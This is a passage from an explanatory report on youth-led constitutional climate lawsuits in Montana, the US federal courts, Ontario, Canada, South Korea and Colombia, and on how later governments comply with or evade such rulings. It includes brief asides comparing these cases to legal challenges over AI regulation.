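Judge Kathy Seeley heard the case over seven days in June 2023, in the country's first constitutional climate trial. The lead plaintiff, Rikki Held, lived on a family ranch. According to Capital & Main's *Teenagers Go to Court to Force Climate Action*, she had complained that the river it depended on dried up one year and flooded the next, and that wildfires had damaged the property. Other plaintiffs described summer smoke, disappearing glaciers and the loss of native wildlife important to their cultures. Projections showed that Montana could warm by almost 10°F (5.6°C) between 2000 and 2100 if emissions continued as usual.

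Before the trial, the state asked for psychiatric examinations of eight plaintiffs, including questions about their drug and alcohol use, but the court refused. Seeley ruled for the plaintiffs in August 2023. Drew and Miller report in *Montana Supreme Court affirms decision in Held, historic youth climate case* that she found Montana's emissions were "proven to be a substantial factor" in climate impacts on the state's environment and in the plaintiffs' injuries. The state did not challenge the findings on climate science when it appealed.

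### Why Montana's judges could provide a remedy

The Montana Supreme Court upheld her ruling on 18 December 2024 by six votes to one. It held that the right to a clean and healthful environment includes a stable climate. The state objected that the delegates to the 1972 constitutional convention had never discussed climate change. The judges answered that Montana's protection against unreasonable searches covers the photos on a mobile phone, which the clause's drafters could not have foreseen either.

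The state also argued that striking down the provision would make no noticeable difference to the global climate. The court accepted that this might be true but considered it irrelevant because, unlike the federal judges, it defined the injury as the violation of the plaintiffs' constitutional right rather than climate change itself. The provision caused that violation by preventing agencies from considering emissions, so striking it down would end the violation.

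The Montana court also said the plaintiffs could have standing even though every Montanan had suffered the same violation. If a shared injury were a reason to refuse standing, it said, "the most injurious and widespread Government actions could be questioned by nobody". This is almost the opposite of the *Juliana* majority's reply to Judge Staton.

Because the right is fundamental, the state had to show that the provision served a compelling interest and was narrowly tailored to it. The provision failed this test because its ban covered nearly all projects, however much they emitted.

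Justice Jim Rice dissented because he thought the injury was abstract, the same for everyone and unconnected to any actual permit. Justice Dirk Sandefur voted with the majority but complained about a "flashy headline-grabbing" case. He pointed out that fossil fuel activities in Montana emitted only about 32 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, less than 1% of the world's total, so ending them all would not appreciably reduce the plaintiffs' injuries. Sandefur is right that *Held* will do little for the climate by itself, but a legislature can violate a right to informed environmental decisions even if they concern a small amount of pollution.

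The *Held* ruling is narrow. It bars the legislature from banning the evaluation of greenhouse gases, but it does not require Montana to cut emissions or refuse any permit. The Montana Supreme Court's *Synopsis of the Case* (2024) says that later permit cases would have to settle whether a particular project needs an evaluation. The rights the court protected were those of young people already alive. The constitution's reference to future generations supported a broad reading of those rights, but the judges did not have to decide whether the unborn have any.

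### The text or the target?

Montana's constitution contains an environmental right and the federal one does not, but this difference only partly explains the two results. The Ninth Circuit assumed for the sake of argument that the right claimed in *Juliana* existed and still dismissed the case. Montana's text mattered indirectly, by giving the right to "all persons". This let the judges treat a violation of the right as an injury in itself, which a court can remedy by striking down a law.

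The choice of target was at least as important. Montana's courts also refused to order a plan, and the state's Supreme Court said that *Juliana* resembled the part of *Held* that the trial court had dismissed. The *Held* plaintiffs won only on the request that a judge could grant without supervising anyone afterwards. The Pennsylvania case *Funk v Wolf* also shows that an explicit constitutional right is not enough. It failed partly because the court did not think an order would redress the harm.

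In a settlement, a state can agree to a plan that its courts might not impose. Hawaii, whose constitution also guarantees a clean and healthful environment, settled a youth case over transport emissions in 2024 by agreeing to plan for zero-emission transport by 2045.

For AI, the closest equivalent to *Held* would be a challenge to a law that forbids officials from examining the risks of AI systems. If a government has only failed to regulate AI, there is no such law to challenge, so a claimant would have to ask for something closer to the plan sought in *Juliana*.

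### What Montana's legislature did next

In 2025 the legislature passed three laws in direct response to the ruling, according to Drew (2025), in *Youth climate activists return to court, sue state over environmental laws*:

- Senate Bill 221 tells agencies to list large projects' emissions of six greenhouse gases but says that these emissions "will not be regulated", the newspaper Flathead Beacon reports. Agencies must leave out "upstream" and "downstream" emissions.
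- House Bill 285 describes environmental reviews as "procedural" and says they are not meant to stop or delay projects, according to the television station KPAX.
- House Bill 291 forbids the state to adopt air quality standards stricter than the federal ones (Flathead Beacon). This means more now that the Trump administration is repealing federal climate rules.

Shanahan, Dillon and Poteat, lawyers at Crowley Fleck, a firm that argued the state's side in *Held*, write in *A Changing Regulatory Climate in Montana* that the legislature has taken steps to implement the decision. This is a defensible description of Senate Bill 221, which replaces a ban on evaluating emissions with a duty to count some of them. But most of a coal mine's emissions come from burning the coal, usually somewhere else, and the new law leaves those out. The judges in *Held* cited with approval a federal ruling that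 a review of a coal mine must include these emissions, but did not make this part of their holding, so the new law may or may not survive.

Thirteen of the *Held* plaintiffs challenged all three laws in December 2025, arguing that they "re-blindfold" state agencies, according to the Climate Litigation Database. They filed directly in the Montana Supreme Court because they considered the matter urgent. On 23 December, five justices unanimously declined to hear the case, noting that the plaintiffs had waited seven months after the laws took effect (Bloomberg Law (2025), in *Montana Top Court Declines Youth Climate Challenges to State Law*) and had not shown why a district court could not handle it (Ehrlick (2025), in *Supreme Court declines to take 'Held' youth challenges to 2025 laws*). The order did not decide whether the laws are constitutional.

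Other disputes in Montana have continued, each over a single agency or project. In October 2026 a coalition sued the state's utility regulator for refusing to consider climate impacts (Juhlin, 2026, *Montana PSC sued over climate change*). A month later, environmental groups dropped their long-running lawsuit over a gas-fired power plant in Laurel after a further review of the plant's air pollution (Tollefson, 2026, *Environmental groups drop lawsuit over Laurel gas plant*).

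### *Lighthiser v Trump*

Our Children's Trust brought a narrower federal case in May 2025. Twenty-two young people, including several plaintiffs from *Held*, challenged three of President Trump's executive orders promoting fossil fuels. They asked the court only to block the orders, not to make the government prepare a plan. A federal judge in Montana heard two days of testimony that September and "reluctantly" dismissed the case in October, according to *Federal Court Dismisses Youth Climate Lawsuit Challenging Trump Executive Orders* (Drew, 2026).

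On 2 June 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges, appointed by Presidents Obama, Biden and Trump, unanimously upheld the dismissal of *Lighthiser v. Trump*. They found that the plaintiffs failed on causation as well as on the remedy. Agencies might have made the same decisions without the challenged orders, and could keep making them under other laws if a court blocked the orders. To enforce a ban, a judge would have to examine hundreds of agency actions and ask whether officials were secretly relying on the orders. The judges saw little difference between this and supervising the plan in *Juliana*.

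Julia Olson, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, objected that the court had told children to file hundreds of separate cases (Inside Climate News, *Appeals Court Affirms Dismissal of Youth Climate Case Against Trump*). The ruling roughly requires that, since the judges wrote that Congress has set procedures for challenging agency decisions and that courts normally review those decisions one by one. In August the appeals court refused to rehear the case before a larger group of judges (Clark, 2026, *Appeals court rejects youth-led challenge of Trump energy orders*).

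On 16 November 2026, 21 petitioners aged 1 to 27 filed *Lighthiser v EPA* in a different federal appeals court, in Washington, D.C. They include Rikki Held and 16 of the plaintiffs from the case against Trump. This time they are challenging a single decision, the EPA's repeal of most of a 2024 rule that limited carbon emissions from existing coal plants and new gas plants. *Youth Launch New Legal Challenge Against Trump's EPA* (Drugmand, 2026) describes the narrow scope as deliberate.

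A court can cancel one repeal without supervising national energy policy, so the remedy should be a much smaller obstacle. Causation may also be easier to show, because Our Children's Trust says the repeal will add more carbon dioxide each year than California's energy use emits, which is far more than a few refineries emit. But the petitioners still rely on the general constitutional rights to life and liberty. If they establish standing, they will have to persuade the judges that these rights protect people from climate change, a question the Ninth Circuit did not decide in either *Juliana* or *Lighthiser v Trump*.

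## Mathur v Ontario: a government repeals the law it is being sued over

In November 2019 seven young people sued the Canadian province of Ontario over its weak emissions target. Six years later, days before a hearing, the province repealed the provisions that required it to have any target.

In 2016 Ontario's Liberal government passed a climate law with a cap-and-trade system, which makes companies hold permits for their emissions. Doug Ford's Progressive Conservatives won the 2018 election and replaced that law with the Cap and Trade Cancellation Act, which still required the province to set a target and produce a climate plan, but the new target was weaker. CTV News' *7 year Ontario climate case heads back to lower court* gives the old target as a cut of 37% from 1990 levels by 2030, and the new one as 30% from 2005 levels. Climate Case Chart's *Mathur et al. v. His Majesty the King in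 Right of Ontario* uses 2005 as the baseline for both. This is probably a mistake, because it would put the two targets only about 14 megatonnes (million tonnes) a year apart, whereas the claimants' evidence put the difference at about 30, equivalent to seven million more cars on the road.

The claimants relied on the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which is part of the constitution and overrides ordinary laws. Section 7 protects life, liberty and security of the person. Section 15 protects equality, and the claimants argued that the target discriminated by age because young people will live with the consequences for longer. They asked the court to declare the target unconstitutional and order Ontario to set one based on science. They invoked the rights of future generations as well as their own, but the judges' findings about danger have so far concerned the claimants and other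 living Ontarians.

Ontario first tried to stop the case by arguing that emissions targets are a political matter. A judge rejected this in November 2020.

### The 2023 answer: no duty to aim higher

The Charter does not mention the climate, and no court had held that it required Ontario to set a target. The claimants therefore had to show that, by setting a target under a statute, the province had become legally responsible for the target's weakness.

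Justice Marie-Andrée Vermette of the Ontario Superior Court agreed with much of their case in April 2023. *A Landmark Decision in Canadian Charter-based Climate Litigation*, by Olszynski, Koshan and colleagues, sets out her reasoning. Scientists had concluded that the world needed to cut emissions by about 45% between 2010 and 2030. For Ontario, that meant a cut of about 52% from 2005 levels, so the province's 30% target would achieve only 58% of the necessary cut. The province did not contest the science, but argued that its emissions were too small to matter. Vermette found that Ontario's contribution to the danger was "real, measurable and not speculative".

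According to Osler's *First justiciable climate claim in Ontario*, the judge refused to decide what share of the world's carbon budget would be fair for Ontario because she did not consider that a legal question. This did not defeat the case, since she could compare Ontario's target with the cut the whole world needed.

Vermette still dismissed the claim, because she thought the claimants were asking for a positive obligation that the Charter does not contain. When a law violates someone's rights, a court can usually strike it down, but these claimants wanted a stricter target rather than no target. She compared climate change to poverty and homelessness, where the Supreme Court of Canada had refused to require the government to provide an adequate standard of living even though it had created a welfare scheme.

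She also considered whether the target would breach section 7 if such an obligation did exist. Section 7 allows the state to endanger people's lives or security only in accordance with "the principles of fundamental justice", which rule out arbitrary measures, among other things. Vermette found that the target was not arbitrary, because it served the law's aim of reducing emissions. On equality, she held that climate change affects young people more than others, but that the target does not cause this difference.

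### The 2024 answer: a government that acts must respect the Charter

The Court of Appeal for Ontario unanimously overturned her decision in October 2024. "This is not a positive rights case," the judges wrote. By passing the 2018 Act, Ontario had "voluntarily assumed a positive statutory obligation to combat climate change", so its target and plan had to comply with the Charter.

The court relied on two Supreme Court decisions, one on health care and one on equal pay in Quebec. Neither recognised a general right to make the government act, but both held that any scheme a government does create must respect people's rights. The appeal judges also thought Vermette had contradicted herself about causation. She had found that the weak target increased the risk to people's lives, then held under section 15 that the target had not caused the greater risk to the young.

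On the separation of powers, the court pointed out that a judge could declare the target unconstitutional without telling Ontario what to replace it with. The court did not decide whether the target violated the Charter. It sent the case back to the Superior Court for a new hearing, partly because the parties might need to bring more evidence.

Striking down the ban on private insurance gave the claimants in the health care case what they wanted, but striking down a weak emissions target helps nobody unless a stronger one replaces it. Vermette had a good point here, and the appeal court's answer to it was elegant but fragile, because it depended entirely on the 2018 Act. The court's approach also means, oddly, that a province has to defend a weak target in court but may not have to defend having no target. Likewise, a government that passed a weak AI safety law could be easier to sue than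 one that passed nothing.

Some commentators worried that the ruling would tempt governments to repeal their climate laws. Two weeks after the judgment, Olszynski and colleagues replied that such risks were "easily overstated". They argued that investors and international agreements would push provinces to keep their laws, and that large polluters might also want to keep them as a defence against damages claims. Ontario repealed the law at issue 13 months after they made this prediction.

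### The repeal

Ontario asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear a further appeal. Bennett Jones' *Ontario Court of Appeal orders rehearing of environmental Charter challenge* (2024) explains that the claimants asked the court to reject that request or, failing that, to consider their own argument that the Court of Appeal should have decided the constitutional questions and the remedy itself. On 1 May 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear either side's challenge. This left the 2024 ruling in place but did not mean that the court agreed with it.

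The new hearing was due to start on 1 December 2025 but did not go ahead. In late November the legislature had passed Bill 68, a budget bill that repealed sections 3 to 5 of the 2018 Act. These sections contained the province's only legal requirements to set emissions targets and to produce and report on a climate plan, according to The Pointer's *Ford government will return to court in youth-led charter challenge* (2026).

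The claimants called the repeal an eleventh-hour attempt to shut down the case and avoid accountability. The Asper Centre, a constitutional rights group at the University of Toronto that had intervened in the case, makes the same accusation in its *Statement on Ontario's Attempts to Avoid its Climate Change Obligations* (2025). It points out that the changes had nothing to do with the budget and that the government limited debate on the 67-page bill. The premier's office partly attributed the changes to economic uncertainty and US tariffs, and the environment minister said that "targets are not as important as results".

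Tariffs may explain why the government wanted less climate policy, but not why it had to change the law that week. But the lawsuit was probably not the only motive. Earlier that autumn, the province's auditor general had reported that Ontario would miss its 2030 target by at least 3.5 megatonnes, and the government had not updated its climate plan since 2021. Repealing the provisions also spared the government that embarrassment.

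The Ford government dropped its predecessor's target when it took office in 2018, and in 2025 it repealed its own statutory duty to have one. A duty created by ordinary statute may therefore not last as long as the government that enacted it. Montana's legislature also changed the law after *Held*, a youth climate case, but it could not remove the constitutional right on which the case was based.

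### What the Superior Court still has to decide

Ontario now argues that the case is moot, meaning that no live dispute remains for a court to settle. The claimants asked the Court of Appeal to reopen its 2024 ruling and decide the constitutional questions itself, but the court refused on 5 August 2026. Polyzogopoulos (2026), in *Court of Appeal Summaries*, reports that the judges saw no need to reopen the appeal because the Superior Court can still choose to hear the case despite the repeal, with further evidence and argument.

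The refusal was therefore a procedural defeat for the claimants, and it did not endorse the repeal. The Superior Court has to settle several questions:

1. Is any part of the case moot? If so, the judge can still hear it. Under a 1989 Supreme Court decision, *Borowski v Canada*, this depends on whether both sides would still argue the case fully, whether it is worth the court's time, and whether a ruling would intrude on the legislature's role.
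2. Did the target violate section 7 or section 15? If it did, Ontario may argue that the violation was a reasonable limit on those rights, which section 1 of the Charter allows.
3. Can the repeal itself, or the lack of any legal duty to set a target, violate the Charter? The claimants would probably have to amend their case to argue this.
4. What remedy would be useful? A declaration that the 2018 target was unconstitutional would not oblige anyone to set a new one, although it could constrain a later government that wanted to pass another weak climate law.

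The third question matters most for whether duties can outlast governments, and Canadian precedent supports both answers. In 1995, another new Conservative government in Ontario repealed a law on equal opportunities in employment. The province's Court of Appeal upheld the repeal in *Ferrel v Ontario* (1998) because the constitution had not required the law in the first place. The same government also repealed a law that let farm workers unionise. In *Dunmore v Ontario* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that leaving those workers without legal protection violated their freedom of association. To make their case resemble *Dunmore*, the *Mathur* claimants would have to show that people cannot enjoy their right to life and security without some climate legislation. That is close to the positive obligation that the Court of Appeal avoided discussing in *Mathur*.

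As of early August 2026, the Superior Court had not set a hearing date. The government had meanwhile abolished the environment ministry division responsible for cutting emissions, according to The Pointer.

### The federal net-zero law

Sophia Mathur, the lead claimant in Ontario, is also suing the federal government. In June 2026, she, two other young people and two organisations applied to the Federal Court, arguing that the government no longer has a credible plan to meet its 2030 emissions target. They rely on the Canadian Net-Zero Emissions Accountability Act of 2021, which requires the government to set targets and publish plans for meeting them. Parliament passed the Act when Justin Trudeau was prime minister, and it now applies to Mark Carney's government.

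The applicants want an order requiring the government to bring its 2030 plan into line with the Act, or at least a declaration that the plan is unlawful, according to The Canadian Press' *Judge rejects federal bid to quash case over greenhouse gas emission targets* (2026). The government's lawyers replied that the court has no power to order steps towards an emissions target, and asked it to throw the case out. On 18 September Justice Patrick Gleeson refused, because the government had not met the high bar for ending a case so early. He did not decide whether the plan is lawful.

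This claim is narrower than the one in *Mathur*, since the applicants do not have to prove that anyone violated their constitutional rights. But the federal parliament can repeal the Act, as it did with an earlier climate law. In 2007 opposition parties passed a law requiring Stephen Harper's government to plan how to meet Canada's target under the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty. The Federal Court held in 2008 that judges could not enforce the law, and in 2012, when Harper had a majority, parliament repealed it through a budget bill.

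### *La Rose*: a claim that no single repeal can end

The government cannot end another federal case, *La Rose v Canada*, by repealing a statute, because the 15 young people who brought it rely on the Charter and do not challenge one particular law. They come from seven provinces and two territories, and they object to the federal government's conduct on climate change as a whole, including its own part in causing emissions. They sued in October 2019 with the support of Our Children's Trust, the organisation behind *Juliana* and *Held*.

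In 2020 a federal judge dismissed the claim as too broad and too political, much as American judges had dismissed *Juliana* earlier that year. The Federal Court of Appeal partly revived it in December 2023. *Canada's first federal youth-led climate trial begins in Federal Court* (Yadav, 2026) reports that Justice Donald Rennie called the section 7 argument "novel" but "not doomed to fail". The court accepted that section 7 might impose positive obligations in exceptional circumstances, and left the trial judge to decide whether this was such a case.

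The appeal court did not revive the public trust or equality claims. Rennie saw the equality claim as a complaint about future inequalities and unfairness between generations, which he did not think a court had the power to address. The trial therefore concerns danger to the lives and security of young people already alive, and even a complete victory would not establish a duty to people not yet born.

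The trial opened in Vancouver on 26 October 2026, as Canada was rolling back its climate policies (Drugmand, 2026, *A Landmark Youth Climate Trial Against the Canadian Government*). One of the first witnesses, Kira Young, described how wildfires had forced her family to leave their home in Yellowknife in 2023.

If the plaintiffs win, the duty would be much harder to remove than the one in Ontario, because amending the Charter requires the agreement of the federal parliament and most of the provinces. However, section 33 lets a legislature declare that a law will apply despite sections 7 and 15, for renewable periods of up to five years. A government could use this to protect a weak climate law. It is less clear how it could protect a failure to act, because there would be no law to attach the declaration to.

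Yadav gives the trial's length as eight weeks, while Root (2026), in *Long-Awaited Climate Change Case Finally Goes to Court in Canada*, gives five. Either way, a judgment before 2027 would be surprisingly quick.

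## Whether governments carry out climate rulings: South Korea, Colombia and the wider record

If the young Canadians win their trial in Vancouver, their government will still have to comply with the judgment. Governments often carry out such rulings late or only in part. South Korea's Constitutional Court gave the legislature 18 months to repair the country's climate law, and the legislature took two years. Colombia's Supreme Court gave the government a few months to plan how to stop deforestation in the Amazon, and people are still clearing the forest eight years later.

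### South Korea: a new law, six months late

South Korea's 2021 climate law set a goal of carbon neutrality by 2050 and included a target for 2030, which the government had set at a 40% cut from 2018 levels, but it had no targets for the years between 2030 and 2050. From 2020 onwards, four groups of claimants, from small children to elderly people, challenged the law and the government's climate plans. One claimant, nicknamed Woodpecker, was a foetus when the parents joined a complaint in 2022 and a toddler by the time of the ruling.

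On 29 August 2024 the court held that the gap after 2030 violated the constitutional right to a healthy environment. According to International IDEA's *Do-Hyun Kim et al v South Korea (Constitutional Court, 2024)*, it gave two main reasons. First, the state must protect people sufficiently, and a law without figures for 2031 to 2049 would push too much of the burden into the future. Second, decisions this important belong in a statute, so the legislature could not leave them to the government.

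The German judges had relied on people's freedom after 2030, having found no breach of the state's duty to protect health. The Korean judges found that the state had breached its duty to protect, which is a more direct basis for nearly the same order. They said the duty also covers future generations, but the burdens of the 2030s and 2040s will mostly fall on people already alive, including the young claimants.

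The claimants lost on the 2030 target, which the court left to the legislature's discretion. According to Setzer and Higham, the court saw no established method for calculating the smallest cut the constitution requires. The claimants also objected to how the government had calculated the cut. It had compared total emissions in 2018 with net emissions in 2030, after subtracting what forests and other sinks absorb, which made the cut look bigger than it was. Five of the nine justices agreed with this objection, but the claimants needed six, according to the Asia Business Daily.

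#### The missed deadline

The court kept the faulty provision in force until 28 February 2026. In South Korea, a provision normally lapses when such a deadline passes, as the country's abortion ban did at the end of 2020. The threat of a lapse was awkward in this case because the provision also contained the 2030 target, which the claimants wanted to keep.

The environment ministry immediately promised to respect the ruling. But in December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and the National Assembly impeached him. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, and Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party became president in June 2025.

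The deadline passed without a new law. *김성환 기후장관 “탄소중립법 개정, 가장 강력한 감축 목표치 제안돼야”* (김, 2026) reports that a year into Lee's presidency, his climate minister, Kim Sung-hwan, blamed the delay on disagreements between the parties and between ministries. Political turmoil therefore explains only part of it.

The assembly had asked about 300 randomly selected citizens to discuss the targets over several weeks early in 2026, including in four televised debates. 한겨레21's *탄소감축 경로 법에 명시됐지만… 부담은 미래세대에* (2026), an article in a Korean news weekly, reports that 77.9% of them wanted to make most of the cuts early. So did 75% of a separate panel representing "future generations", which in practice meant young people already alive.

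#### What the assembly enacted

The National Assembly passed the amendment on 26 August 2026, almost exactly two years after the ruling, and it became law on 8 September. It sets a range for each target year instead of a single figure:

| Year | Lower end of the range | Upper end of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 53% | 61% |
| 2040 | 69% | 80% |
| 2045 | 84% | 90% |

These are cuts from 2018 levels. The president will set the exact targets within each range by decree (Financial News, 2026). The conservative People Power Party wanted the lower figures, which lie on a straight line from 2018 to carbon neutrality in 2050. The Democratic Party favoured the faster path of the upper figures, in line with a 1.5°C limit.

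If emissions fall evenly between the target years and reach zero in 2050, the lower path, with its smaller cuts, releases about 40% more greenhouse gas between 2035 and 2050 than the upper one. The emissions trading scheme and other major regulations will follow the lower path, according to 한겨레21. A coalition of campaign groups called the upper targets a deception because only the lower ones have legal force.

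The assembly has filled the gap that the court identified, and the government must now also draw up an emissions reduction plan every five years (최 (2026), in *정부, 5년마다 탄소감축 로드맵 의무화*). It is less clear that the new law spreads the burden fairly, which was the point of having targets. That could lead to another complaint.

The ruling probably made South Korea's climate targets somewhat more ambitious. The country had already pledged the same 53% to 61% range for 2035 under the Paris Agreement, after industry had argued for 53%. Setzer and Higham report that Youn Sejong, a lawyer for the young claimants, thinks the pledge would have been weaker without the ruling. He is not a neutral witness, but the ruling featured prominently in the debate.

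South Korea is a fairly easy test of whether a ruling can survive a change of government, because the new president's party wanted stricter targets than the previous president's party. A government that opposed the ruling would have had more reason to let the deadline pass without acting.

### Colombia: an order to save a forest

Twenty-five children and young adults, aged 7 to 26, sued the Colombian government in January 2018 with the help of Dejusticia, a human rights organisation in Bogotá. At the Paris climate summit in 2015, the government had promised to end net deforestation in the Amazon by 2020. Deforestation rose by 44% between 2015 and 2016, according to *Colombian supreme court issues ground-breaking ruling on Amazonian deforestation* (Foggin, 2018).

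The claimants lost in a lower court but won in the Supreme Court on 5 April 2018. The judges recognised the Colombian Amazon itself as a "subject of rights" that is entitled to conservation and restoration (Climate Litigation Database's *Future Generations v. Ministry of the Environment and Others*). They made several orders:

- The national government had to produce action plans against deforestation in the Amazon. ESCR-Net, a network of human rights groups, gives the deadlines as four to five months, depending on the plan.
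- The government also had to draw up an "Intergenerational Pact for the Life of the Colombian Amazon" with the claimants and others.
- Municipalities in the Amazon had to update their land-use plans and include measures to reduce deforestation, according to Natural Justice's *Environmental Court Case Series Future Generations Case Summary* (2020).

By July 2018 the environment ministry had held five workshops in five Amazon municipalities. Juan Manuel Santos left the presidency in August, so most of the work fell to his successor, Iván Duque, who had not made the Paris promise. Dejusticia later accused the government of failing to carry out the order.

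Duque's best-known response to deforestation was Operation Artemisa, a military campaign that began in 2019. Gustavo Petro, who became president in 2022, relied more on paying farmers to conserve forest and on negotiating with armed groups. Both presidents had reasons other than the ruling to act, and neither came close to achieving what the court had wanted.

Colombia lost about 197,000 hectares of forest in 2018 and 172,000 in 2020, according to official figures, with well over half of the loss in the Amazon. The government missed its goal of zero net deforestation by a wide margin. Annual forest loss nationwide fell to about 79,000 hectares in 2023, then rose to about 114,000 in 2024. At least some of the drop was unrelated to the court ruling. A guerrilla faction that controlled much of Colombia's Amazon region had told farmers to stop felling trees, and clearing increased again after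 the faction relaxed the ban.

The Colombian order was harder to carry out than the Korean one, so the difference in compliance doesn't show that Koreans respect their courts more. The Korean court asked one legislature to put numbers into one law. The Colombian court gave the president, ministries and a string of small municipalities only months to plan how to stop ranchers and land grabbers in areas where the state had little control.

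Lawyers may be partly to blame. A commentary on the case, published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, says that human rights specialists have paid more attention to winning judgments than to following them up. Its writer had begun working with the young claimants to press for compliance.

### Compliance and lower emissions are different things

International IDEA's *Climate Rulings Implementation Tracker* follows what governments do after major climate rulings. Entries record what the court ordered, any deadline, the government's response and a status such as "implemented" or "in progress". The tracker's home page does not give the share of rulings with each status, and such a figure would be hard to interpret because major rulings attract more attention and pressure than most.

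The categories are also not clear-cut. The tracker lists *Urgenda* as implemented, for example, although Dutch emissions later rose again. In November 2026 its Korean entry was still marked "in progress", even though, according to the entry's text, the government had carried out the order. Either label is defensible, because the assembly has passed the required law but hardly any of the emission cuts have happened yet.

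A government complies with a court order by doing what the order requires, even though emissions may stay high afterwards. Emissions may also fall for other reasons, such as a recession or a pandemic. If a court orders a parliament to set an emissions target for 2040, parliament can comply within a year, but nobody will know until 2040 whether the country has met the target.

Even when emissions fall after a ruling, it's hard to say what would have happened without it. The German parliament tightened its climate law a few weeks after *Neubauer*, but an election was also approaching. Switzerland passed one of the laws it later cited as compliance before the Strasbourg court ruled. Ministers sometimes say that a court made them act. As International IDEA notes, the Dutch climate minister told parliament in 2019 that limits on coal power and a tax on imported waste were responses to the *Urgenda*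 appeal ruling. That is good evidence, though a minister may also blame judges for an unpopular measure the government wanted anyway.

#### What the research has found

Researchers have found effects on several things other than emissions, and Setzer and Higham summarise the results:

- Rulings on national climate policy have led to new legislation in Ireland, Germany, the Netherlands and South Korea.
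- When claimants win such cases, the share prices of renewable energy companies tend to rise and those of coal companies tend to fall.
- People seem more willing to accept climate measures when they hear about them in connection with a court ruling that protects rights.

The share prices are interesting because investors lose money if they misjudge what governments will do, but the prices reflect only what investors expect. A coal company's shares could fall on the day of a judgment and recover a year later if the government has done nothing.

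A team at the University of Bari in Italy is studying around 500 cases using process tracing, which reconstructs the steps between a ruling and a later decision. If a ruling changed a policy, it should have left traces in cabinet papers, parliamentary debates or letters like the Dutch minister's. For now, Setzer and Higham conclude that researchers can't say with confidence when climate litigation leads to real change.

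The effects of cases about single projects are easier to see. In *Finch v Surrey County Council* (2024), the UK Supreme Court ruled that planners must consider the emissions from burning a well's oil before they approve the well. Drilling at the site stopped, and developers later abandoned a coal mine project in Cumbria. But a refinery that would have bought the Surrey oil may buy oil elsewhere, so world emissions may fall by less than burning the Surrey oil would have produced.

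Bookman, Doyle and colleagues (2025) warn in *Let the Courts Decide?* that people may become disillusioned with democracy when a court's decision has no effect. This gives judges some reason to prefer an order that the government is likely to follow over a more ambitious one.

### How a later government can escape a ruling

A government that dislikes a court ruling against its predecessor rarely needs to defy it openly. It has at least seven other options, and each calls for a different safeguard.

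#### Repeal the law

When a ruling depends on a statute, parliament can repeal the statute, as Ontario did. The best protection is a constitutional right or a treaty that would still require action after the repeal.

It can also help if the state has already spent or committed money, because a grant is harder to take back than a promise. In 2025 the US Congress repealed the section of a climate law that funded a large programme of green grants. *Climate Litigation Updates (August 31, 2026)* (Barry and Tigre, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court nevertheless upheld an order stopping the Environmental Protection Agency from cancelling the grants. Five of the ten judges thought the repeal probably did not affect money the agency had already paid out. The protection is incomplete, since the court kept further payments on hold.

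#### Weaken the replacement

A court that orders a new law without specifying its content lets the government choose a weak one. The lower end of South Korea's ranges is an example. A numerical target in the judgment prevents this, as the 25% in *Urgenda* did, but judges need a credible source for the number.

Numbers also go out of date. By recent scientific estimates, the world will use up its remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C within a few years. A country may then be unable to obey a court order to stay within its share. Some claimants therefore argue that a rich country that has used up its share must pay for cuts elsewhere, as three activist groups are now doing in a case against the UK government.

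#### Delay

New York's 2019 climate law required the state's environmental agency to issue regulations by January 2024. The agency didn't, and campaigners sued in March 2025. The agency argued that the regulations would cost residents too much, but the court ruled that cost did not excuse disobeying a clear statute and set a new deadline of February 2026. The agency appealed, which suspended the order, and by mid-2026 it still had not issued the regulations. Setzer and Higham report that Governor Kathy Hochul was meanwhile lobbying to soften the law.

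A deadline therefore works best when the state is penalized for missing it. France's highest administrative court fined the state €10 million in 2021 for failing to reduce air pollution quickly enough. It also helps when an order stays in force during an appeal, as the one in *Urgenda* did.

#### Comply on paper

A government may publish the plan that a court demanded and then not carry it out. This is probably the most common danger with orders to make a plan, because a plan is easy to write. Lozada and Çalı (2025), in *From Litigation to Implementation*, discuss several remedies that can make such inaction harder, including continuing supervision, expert advisory bodies and staged orders with clear benchmarks. The Council of Europe's supervision of Switzerland has some of these features. But the American judges in *Juliana* refused to take on a supervisory role.

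Courts can also refuse to let authorities fix a flawed decision with a formality. In August 2026 South Africa's Constitutional Court cancelled a company's right to search for oil and gas off the Wild Coast. A lower court would have let the authorities repair the original decision, mainly by consulting local communities. The Constitutional Court held that consulting them more than ten years late would not make up for failing to do so at the start. The original decision had also ignored climate change, which consultation would not fix.

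Judges cannot monitor compliance alone. International IDEA staff argued in a 2026 commentary that carrying out a ruling also depends on parliaments that scrutinise the government and elections that give it a mandate to act. They added that political donations from fossil fuel companies can weaken both the scrutiny and the mandate.

#### Restrict who may sue

New Zealand's parliament used legislation to stop a climate case before it reached trial. Michael Smith, a Māori climate spokesperson, had spent years suing seven companies over their emissions, and in February 2024 the country's highest court let the case go to trial. The trial was due to start in April 2027 and last 15 weeks. According to Barry and Tigre, a law that came into force on 24 August 2026 ended the case and banned similar claims in future.

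Smith was suing companies rather than the state, but a government could use the same method to protect itself. Irish politicians are discussing a milder version, which would limit the use of Ireland's climate law to challenge infrastructure projects in court.

A guaranteed right of access to a court is the main safeguard. The European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had violated this right by refusing to hear the association of older women. No comparable regional court has authority over New Zealand, and New Zealand's judges cannot strike down an act of parliament.

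Claimants can also protect earlier victories by returning to court. About a fifth of the climate cases filed in the United States in 2025 were attempts to stop the government from undoing climate policies or withholding funds. A claimant who can use the same legal right against each new government is much better protected than one with a single order that expires.

#### Amend the constitution

If a climate ruling rests on the constitution, a government can try to amend the constitution. In South Korea, this takes a two-thirds vote in the National Assembly and a referendum. Few governments would attempt it over climate targets alone, but a larger reform could also remove environmental rights.

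Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives rights to nature, which a new constitution could have removed. In November 2025 President Daniel Noboa, who had clashed repeatedly with the Constitutional Court, asked voters to approve an assembly to write one, and they refused. The campaign was mostly about crime, foreign military bases and presidential power, so the result is weak evidence of how voters value the rights of nature. It does illustrate why requiring a referendum is a stronger safeguard than requiring a parliamentary majority.

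#### Change the court

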